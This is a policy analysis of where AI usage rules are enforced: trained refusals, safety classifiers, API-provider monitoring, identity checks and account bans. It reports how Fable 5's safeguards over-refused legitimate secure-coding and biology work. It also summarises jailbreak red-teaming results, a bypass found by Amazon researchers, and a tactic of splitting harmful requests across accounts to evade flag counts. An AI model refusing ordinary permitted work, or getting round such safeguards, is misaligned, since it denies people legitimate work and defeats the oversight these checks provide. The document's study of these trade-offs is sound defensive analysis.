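# Where to enforce AI usage rules: in the model or in the infrastructure that runs it

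## The layers of an AI service and what enforcing a rule involves

Companies that supply artificial intelligence (AI) publish rules on what customers may do with it. Common rules forbid writing malware, running scams or producing sexual images of children. These rules do little to stop a determined person until somebody enforces them, and several parties can. The developer can train the model to refuse forbidden requests. A firm that sells access to the model, stores it, processes payments for it or rents out the computers it runs on can cut the customer off. These parties know different things about the user and have different powers, so the choice of who enforces a rule affects how much misuse stops and how many legitimate customers lose service.

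### One request, from the application down to the chips

The AI stack is the chain of suppliers and systems behind an AI answer. Suppose a tenant asks a housing-advice app for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The small company behind the app has no model of its own, so it buys access to one of the Claude Fable models from the developer Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses Bedrock to run other companies' models for paying customers.

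The application is the top layer. It has the tenant's login, adds the company's instructions to the question, and sends the combined text to Bedrock through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A key sent with the text identifies the company's account but normally not the tenant.

AWS is the API provider in this example, the firm that runs a model on servers and sells access to it. Bedrock checks the account before the model receives anything. For example, according to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer whose settings forbid AWS to keep prompts gets an error when calling a model whose developer requires AWS to keep them. If the request passes, the model either writes the letter or produces a refusal, which is a trained response declining the request. Safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, can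 also block the exchange. The computation runs on specialised chips in a data center. The firm that rents out those chips is the compute provider, which here is also AWS. The chips come from designers and manufacturers such as NVIDIA and TSMC. The letter then returns to the tenant by the same route.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organization "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that the other's AI work depends on. They prefer to describe these relationships as a network rather than a chain, partly because one firm often occupies several layers. For example, OpenAI develops models and also runs a chatbot, while Google trains models through Google DeepMind and rents out computing power through Google Cloud.

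The layers also depend on how a customer gets the model. If the housing company had bought access directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would have been the API provider. If the company had used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it could have downloaded the model from a model host, a service that stores models for download or runs other people's models for customers. It could then have run the model on rented chips or its own, without an API provider.

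### Usage policies and the contracts that carry them

A usage policy sets out in writing what customers may do with a company's AI or infrastructure, and it binds them by contract. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman surveyed the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and distinguished them from what he calls model behavior policies, which govern the model's output. The two only partly overlap. For instance, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text. Similarly, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block by the company's real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation, so refusals cannot simply be counted as breaches.

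Parts of a usage policy repeat the law, and most policies ban illegal use in general. Policies differ from the law in who writes them and what happens to people who break them. A company can forbid legal activities, as Anthropic does by banning erotic chats and sustained, needless cruelty toward its models. A company can also make exceptions. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. Klyman warned that privately negotiated terms may leave regulators and the public wrongly believing that the published policy governs all use. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company change the terms on 30 days' notice. The usual penalty for breaking the rules is loss of service. A business customer that objects must first try to settle the matter informally, and after 45 days either side can take it to binding arbitration, without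 a jury or a class action.

Governments have mostly not regulated the content of these policies. At the time of Klyman's survey, the European Union's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms building on the models, but not to enforce those policies. China's interim rules of 2023 did require providers to act against illegal use, through warnings, limits on functions or suspension.

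Anthropic's policy covers the tenant with the broken boiler, who has probably never read it, and everyone else who submits text to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud firm, an authorized reseller or another company's app. The policy is applied to these users through contracts. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer and its users may use the service only in line with the policy, and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic may suspend the customer if it reasonably believes that any of those users is in breach. The customer must also defend Anthropic against outside claims that arise from such a breach, and may not resell the service without approval. These terms give the housing company a financial reason to police its own users, whom Anthropic may be unable to identify.

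A cloud service adds a second set of rules. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as sold by Anthropic, under a version of the same commercial terms. AWS (2025) also applies its own Responsible AI Policy to other companies' models, and that policy bars customers from misusing them or letting others do so. AWS prohibits using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control, while Anthropic prohibits designing weapons at all, so a customer who wants to keep access must follow whichever rule is stricter. AWS itself sells Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Bedrock, under their own licenses.

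For a downloaded model, the license has to serve as the whole contract. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, point to use restrictions in the licenses of widely used families such as Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek, and argue that tools for tracking adherence are urgently needed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 top open-weight models and found that only 21.2% referred to a usage policy in their model card, the document that accompanies a release. Developers of such models have no user account to suspend, and the same study notes that they often lack practical means to monitor or remedy what happens downstream.

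### Five jobs

Usage enforcement means detecting breaches of a usage rule and acting on them. It involves five jobs: setting the rule, detecting possible breaches, deciding whether the rule was broken, acting on that decision, and hearing appeals from anyone affected.

Different firms can do different jobs. For the Claude Fable models on Bedrock, Anthropic sets its usage rules and makes human review a condition of access, and AWS does most of the rest. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers check stored traffic, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS may then email the customer about its use of the service, and may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or fails to reply. How customers can challenge a decision is the least defined part. AWS directs customers with questions to its support staff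 and sets out no appeal procedure on that page, while a dispute under Anthropic's terms goes to arbitration.

When a model refuses a request, it completes the middle steps of this sequence (detecting, deciding and acting) in a single answer, usually within seconds. No one hears an appeal, but the user can rephrase the request. In a few fields, professionals can also apply for looser safeguards, as Anthropic allows for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

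Technical research has concentrated on detection and action. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms for governing models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, with no category for appeals. It judges that 15 of them rely on technology already in commercial production. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping detection and action distinct even within one compute provider. The provider might act on information from law enforcement rather than its own observations, and a breach it finds might call for a report to the authorities rather than a shutdown. So the firm best able to detect a breach need not be the one that decides how to respond.

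### What each layer can see and do

In an AI supply chain, each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out. The table shows the usual arrangement, though some contracts and products differ.

| Layer | Identity | Payment | Prompts and answers | Traffic and chip use | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
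| Application | Its own users | Its own users' payments | Those that pass through the app | Its own requests | Block a prompt, close a user's account |
| Model | Only what the conversation contains | None | The conversation it is processing | None | Refuse one request |
| API provider | Its direct customer, seldom that customer's users | The direct customer's | Yes, within limits set by contract | Requests per account | Block an answer, slow, suspend or end an account |
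| Model host, storing files | Uploaders, and downloaders who log in | Often none | None after download | Number of downloads | Remove a file or restrict access to it |
| Model host, running models | Its direct customer | The direct customer's | Yes, within limits set by contract | Requests per account | Suspend one model or the whole service |
| Compute provider | Its direct customer | The direct customer's | Normally none | Chip hours, power use, network traffic | Slow or shut down a workload, revoke an account |
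| Chip maker | The buyer | The sale | None | Normally none after sale | Decline to sell |
| Payment firm | The merchant | The merchant's transactions | None | None | Stop processing payments |

The entries for compute providers come from Heim and colleagues, who drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews. They found that providers already record chip hours for billing and that customers can hardly falsify those records. Names, addresses and other identity data are easier to fake. Providers may require little information for an account. Under its customer agreement, AWS requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment, although a provider can add know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify a customer's identity.

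How much a firm can see of its customers' activity depends on the service it is selling. When AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, it handles the prompts and can store them. When it rents out bare chips, it normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues use "compute provider" only for the second kind of business, in which customers decide what to run on the hardware, and exclude services that sell ready-made models. A company that operates at several layers therefore has different information about its customers at each one, and its chip-rental business normally cannot learn everything its model business could.

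A new contract can immediately change which firm sees customers' prompts and answers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic keep this data for 30 days, with human review. For earlier models, the data had stayed inside AWS. By November, AWS kept the text of Fable conversations for up to 30 days and did any reviewing itself, and Anthropic did not receive it. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS kept nothing. All of these arrangements were technically possible, and the firms chose among them.

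Enforcement becomes less precise further down the stack. A refusal affects one request, but a compute provider that shuts down a workload cuts off every user who depends on it, including those who did nothing wrong. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the business newsletter Stratechery in 2021 that if one client of an application running on Google's servers breaks the rules, Google often has no technical way to single that client out. Shutting off the whole application would be inappropriate and perhaps illegal, he said, so Google tells its direct customer to pass the obligation on to its own clients.

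### The internet's comparable layers

Internet companies faced a similar choice earlier. A platform such as Facebook can delete a single post, but the firms beneath it can often do little except drop the whole site. These firms include web hosts, which supply servers, and content delivery networks such as Cloudflare, which keep copies of a site close to readers and can absorb attacks meant to knock it offline. They also include domain registrars, which sell site names, and payment networks, which carry sites' income. Executives of Stripe, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cloudflare told Stratechery that infrastructure firms should mostly leave moderation to the services built on top of them. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) gives more weight to whether customers have a realistic alternative. It regards payment processors and app stores as close to essential but thinks most sites can replace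 a content delivery network, which would give Cloudflare less power than its low place in the stack suggests. The analogy with AI is limited because a web host can read a public page, while a compute provider normally cannot read prompts, and because the web has no close counterpart to a model that refuses requests.

### Four tests

The layers can be compared on four tests. The first, *effectiveness*, is how much enforcement at a layer reduces the prohibited use after accounting for displacement, which occurs when blocked users move to another supplier. A control can be in wide commercial use and still do poorly on this test. None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model on its own.

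*Accountability* is the extent to which outsiders can find out who made an enforcement decision and under what rule, and can hold that party responsible. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. Splitting the five jobs among several firms can weaken accountability further, since each firm can blame another.

*Due process* means a customer facing a sanction gets notice, reasons and a fair chance to have a mistake corrected. It matters most for false positives, which are legitimate requests, accounts or customers that an enforcer wrongly treats as breaking the rules. In its commercial terms, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension but accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes.

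*Concentration* is how far enforcement at a layer leaves decisions about access to a few firms that customers cannot realistically replace. Cen and colleagues describe such points in the supply chain as chokepoints, where a few actors control the flow of something others need. Low concentration can make enforcement less effective. If the housing company loses one of several API providers, it can move to another, but so can a fraudster. If only two or three firms rent out enough computing power, both may be unable to find a replacement.

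## Enforcement in the model: trained refusals and safety classifiers

Trained refusals and safety classifiers let a developer enforce a usage rule on each request as it arrives, whoever the customer is. Anthropic and OpenAI use both. The two methods fail in different ways, and only trained refusals stay with a model when someone copies it.

### How developers train refusals

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which doesn't teach it which requests to decline. Developers usually add refusals in three steps. First, they write a policy on what the model should answer, decline or answer in part. Then they collect or generate example requests, pair them with suitable responses, and train the model to imitate those responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a request, a person or another model scores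 each answer against the policy, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The examples have to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions poison, including a question from a worried parent.

Newer models also reason about the rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. The card says this allows the models to follow specific guidelines and makes them more resistant to attempts to bypass those guidelines.

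This training makes refusals more likely rather than installing a fixed list of forbidden topics. Unusual wording can change the odds, so developers measure the results statistically. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded those replies automatically. It predicted that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy and about 70 would contain forbidden sexual content, up from about 50. These figures describe the model without its classifiers, in ordinary conversations where few people are trying to defeat it. They do not count harmless requests that the model refused.

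Trained refusals are part of the model's parameters, or weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets them and can train them away.

### How a classifier screens a live exchange

Classifiers stay on the provider's servers, so someone with only a copy of the model's weights has no classifier unless they install one. When a researcher coaxed Claude Fable 5 into continuing after it had refused, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a true jailbreak. The company said its strongest protections run separately from the model, so getting past a refusal does not switch them off.

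Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a document that describes allowed and forbidden content in plain language. For example, it allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used such a document to generate many artificial examples, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. A developer can change the rules by editing the document, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

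Checking requests and answers separately turned out to be a weakness, because some answers look harmless until one reads the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore designed a system that considers both together. It guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and handles an exchange as follows:

1. While Claude reads the request and writes its answer, a very small classifier called a probe scores the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway. The system averages the scores over recent words, so that one odd word does not trigger it.
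2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer reaches the user as normal.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier. This one is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, retrained for the purpose.
4. The system combines the two scores with roughly equal weight. If the result is too high, it blocks the rest of the answer.

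Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, because most traffic never reaches the more compute-intensive classifier. That overhead is low enough for a provider to screen all traffic.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has described the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in unusual detail. It released the model in June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to a small group of vetted partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. What the public can do with Fable 5 therefore depends heavily on its classifiers.

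Cybersecurity is a hard field for them because so much of it is dual use, meaning that the same work can serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
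| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

Prohibited uses are those that help attackers far more than they help defenders, though some also have legitimate purposes. Defenders regularly practice evading detection, for instance, but Anthropic bans it because real attackers do it so often and it can cause so much harm.

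The precautionary blocking comes from what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A classifier gives each exchange a score, and some harmful requests will score lower than they should. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more of these but also blocks more requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which let it release the model's other abilities widely without waiting for a more precise classifier.

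At launch, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Security professionals ran into them more often. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, quoted an IBM research head as saying that Fable 5 refused to read even a blog post remotely related to cybersecurity. Another researcher reported that the words "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is on Anthropic's list of benign uses.

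When a request is blocked, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback makes false positives less harmful because the user still gets an answer. An attacker also gets an answer, but only from the less capable model. The fallback helps least when the user needed the stronger model.

Amazon researchers soon reported a way around the safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Using the bypass, the researchers had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this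 classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence about the next one. Anthropic said the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Closing this gap, which Anthropic considered minor, meant more false positives for ordinary programmers.

A developer can also reduce false positives without dropping the rule. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked inside and outside experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly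 get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The retraining changed what every Fable 5 user could get without requiring a change to the published usage policy.

The improvement has been smaller in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1, a later version, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

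### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The dispute over the Amazon report showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

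The score adds up four ratings:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or types of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

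Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon finding would presumably also score at or near zero, because many weaker models could reproduce it.

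This makes the scale more useful than a count of jailbreaks, but a severity level can change when a competitor releases a new model. The most important rating also depends on judgment about what attackers can already do. A developer grading a flaw in its own product has a reason to rate the capability gain low, and the ban on lowering the final score does not prevent that.

### How well the safeguards hold

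Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A rate like this can understate the risk, because a blocked attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence still helps. Testers therefore also measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field.

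Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to find its flaws, try to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They tested four designs:

| Classifier design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live requests flagged |
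|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, checking requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier checking both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last design resisted attacks best. In an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found only one vulnerability and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The same number of attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities at the previous generation's rate and about two at the rate of the two classifiers in sequence. With numbers this small, luck could explain much of the difference. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

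The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. Anthropic presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, so at most 0.05% of queries were false positives. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own version of the older design. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so chemists and biologists are probably wrongly flagged more often than other users.

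People outside the reward program had more success finding jailbreaks than those in it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

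AISI saw a similar pattern when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that finding it took six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

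Six hours is still an improvement on earlier models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of such testing with leading developers, Davies also reported that the work had become much harder, although his team had broken every frontier model it tested.

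*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, provides the most direct comparison between companies. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one. The estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

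FAR.AI tested a selection of attacks and held some back, so these results do not show that the two stronger models are secure. The news site Forkast reported that AISI had found potentially more severe jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 than of Fable 5. The large gap between companies matters more for effectiveness, because a person whom Fable 5 refuses can take the same request to a system with weaker safeguards for the price of a restaurant meal. Strong safeguards on one model therefore prevent much less harm when another model of similar ability is easy to break than when the guarded model can do something the others cannot.

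### Why a good classifier still blocks mostly legitimate requests

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier blocks far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked request in 527 is harmful.

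Both error rates are close to those of Anthropic's first classifiers. The number of harmful requests is an assumption, and the share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on it. With 10,000 harmful requests among the 10 million, about one block in six would be correct.

Better detection would help little, because a perfect detector would stop only five more harmful requests. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the provider would wrongly block about 5,000 requests, and one block in 54 would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 105,000.

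Whether 50,000 mistakes are acceptable depends on how much each one affects the user and what the 95 harmful requests would have led to. Sending 50,000 harmless questions to a slightly weaker model is justified if the harmful requests could have helped someone build a biological weapon, but not if they were only for rude poems. A provider should not treat a flag as proof of misuse. Closing an account after every flag would punish hundreds of innocent customers for each guilty one, so a heavier penalty needs more evidence than the classifier supplies.

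### Is safety a property of the model?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better models and classifiers can solve the problem. They argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an answer does harm usually depends on facts outside the conversation. A phishing email, for example, may tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. The text is the same as in an honest email, and the harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

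Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem elsewhere. Someone developing a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterward. Neither needs a jailbreak, so making the model harder to jailbreak does not help. They conclude that the main defenses, such as email filters, should be where attackers use the output. They also expect a provider to find misuse more easily by reviewing an account afterward, when analysts can study hundreds of requests and perhaps the attack itself.

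Narayanan and Kapoor do allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing the context. A model cannot tell whether an adult shown in a nude image consented, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a developer might reasonably refuse all nudes, because that restricts users much less than refusing to write any emails.

That concession leads to the best reply, Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), which argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A developer can enforce a rule well without knowing each user's intentions if it knows whether refusing a whole category of requests would prevent more harm than it causes. Anthropic's ban on ransomware passes that test easily, since few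 defenders need to write ransomware.

New capabilities have also strengthened the case for refusing. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that information on making pathogens was already on the internet. By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that they could not find elsewhere. If Anthropic's assessment of its own model is right, a refusal now withholds something that a search engine would not provide.

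Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument still describes the hardest cases well. They predicted that the only way to ensure a model never helped bioterrorists would be for it to refuse to help with any bioengineering, and Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Much of this blocking proved unnecessary once the classifier was retrained to recognize ordinary health questions. But retraining did not solve the problem for professional researchers, whose legitimate work can look just like preparation for an attack. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk cybersecurity work differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A model cannot check either from the text of a request, so someone who can verify the customer has to decide whether to allow it.

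Whether a rule should be enforced in the model depends on how often a breach is recognizable from the conversation alone. Enforcement in the model suits rules against content that is harmful in itself and rules against dangers severe enough to justify blocking many legitimate users, but it does little against scams written in ordinary language.

### A rule enforced mainly by ending the conversation

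Nearly all the evidence that someone has broken Anthropic's ban on sustained, needless cruelty toward its models is in the conversation. Anthropic added the ban to its usage policy in October 2026, and the policy tracker ConductAtlas gives November 12 as the date the new version took effect. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports, citing a post from the Claude developer team, that the ban is enforced mainly by letting Claude end abusive conversations. The ban is aimed at extreme cases, and people may still criticize Claude, lose patience with it or test it.

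Anthropic had introduced this ability a year earlier in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* describes it as a last resort, for use after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. According to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, the user can immediately start another conversation from the same account. Ending the chat therefore does not prevent a determined user from resuming the abuse in a new one.

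As Sood notes, the new rule does not mention bans, but Anthropic reserves the right to limit or close an account for any suspected breach of its policy. The word "needless" makes the rule depend partly on the user's purpose. A researcher testing how Claude responds to abuse may send the same messages as someone who is cruel for fun, and Claude has no reliable way to tell them apart. Closing an account would therefore call for more care than ending a chat, since a researcher whose chat is ended by mistake can open a new one.

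## Enforcement by the API provider: identity checks, monitoring and account bans

An API provider can often find out things that the model cannot, such as whether someone who asks for code to break into a bank works for a security firm the bank hired. The provider manages the account, so it can ask for identification, compare the user's requests over time and look for other accounts that behave similarly. It can also close the account rather than just refuse a single request.

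### From sign-up to sanction

Most people can start using a chatbot with little more than an email address, and paying customers add a card. Only some users later face stronger know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it may ask for identification when someone wants certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. An individual must show a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, such as to review an appeal. TechRadar reported that the plan made some users worry about what would happen to their data. Anthropic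 says it uses the data only to confirm identity and never to train models.

The US government's June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 exposed the limits of these checks. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to separate customers by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm adds that checking people who log in directly would not have been enough, because a company's internal software can pass an employee's request to the model automatically, and the provider may see only the company's API key. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) described a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around the most capable AI systems.

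After sign-up, the provider needs a record of what the customer does. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, but it did not keep the prompts and answers of some business customers, under an arrangement called zero data retention. Under the 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it keeps those customers' conversations with these models too. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the stated purposes were to catch new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. A live classifier has to judge an exchange while the user waits, whereas stored conversations let the provider search later for newly discovered techniques. However, if an attack began two months ago, the evidence from its first month will normally have been deleted, although Anthropic keeps some data for longer.

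The provider can look for patterns that don't show up in any single request. One account may ask for the same kind of help against dozens of unrelated companies, several new accounts may share a payment card, or an API key that a firm in Ohio has used for a year may start sending requests from another continent at night. Software can flag these cases, and human reviewers can read the conversations to check for an innocent explanation.

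If the reviewers find a breach, the provider can warn the customer, restrict, suspend or ban the account, or tell the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt others, and that it may contact the police if the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A verified identity could make such a report more useful, since the police may not be able to identify someone from an email address. But Anthropic says it shares verification data beyond its fraud-prevention partners only when a valid legal process requires it. On that wording, a voluntary report would not include the user's passport details.

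### How much several flags prove

A single flag from a classifier is weak evidence against a customer. In the earlier example, only about one in 527 blocked requests was harmful. A provider that can count flags by account has much better evidence, at least for ordinary customers.

Suppose an innocent customer sends 200 requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them. The customer can expect 200 × 0.005 = 1 flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least ten flags is

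P(10 or more) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.005^k × 0.995^(200−k), for k from 10 to 200,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 200. The sum is about 0.00000009, or slightly less than 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose there are 10 million accounts with 200 requests each, and 100 of the accounts belong to attackers who each make 20 harmful requests. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, an attacker can expect about 20 flags in total and will almost certainly get at least ten. Only about one innocent account will get that many. Sending the roughly 101 accounts that reach ten flags to human reviewers would be a very good use of the reviewers' time, because 100 of those accounts belong to attackers.

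This calculation assumes that errors fall at random, which is wrong for people who work in security. A classifier that wrongly flags one of a penetration tester's requests will probably flag the next one too, because she does the same kind of work all day. If it wrongly flags 5% of her requests, she can expect ten flags in 200 requests and has about a 55% chance of getting at least ten. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to people like her. About 54,500 of them will reach ten flags, and only one in roughly 550 of all accounts that reach ten flags will belong to an attacker, which is no better than the result from a single flag in the earlier example.

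The provider also can't solve this by raising the threshold, because a tester whose requests trigger the classifier one time in ten will collect about 20 flags, as many as the attacker. Human reviewers can recognize some of the mistakes, but a real attacker's conversation may look as professional as the tester's, so reviewers need evidence from outside the conversation.

Attackers can also keep the number of flags on each account low by spreading their requests across many accounts. Someone who makes 20 harmful requests from 20 accounts will get about one flag on each, which is what an innocent customer gets. The provider has to discover that the accounts are connected before it can add up the flags.

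### Vetted access for security professionals

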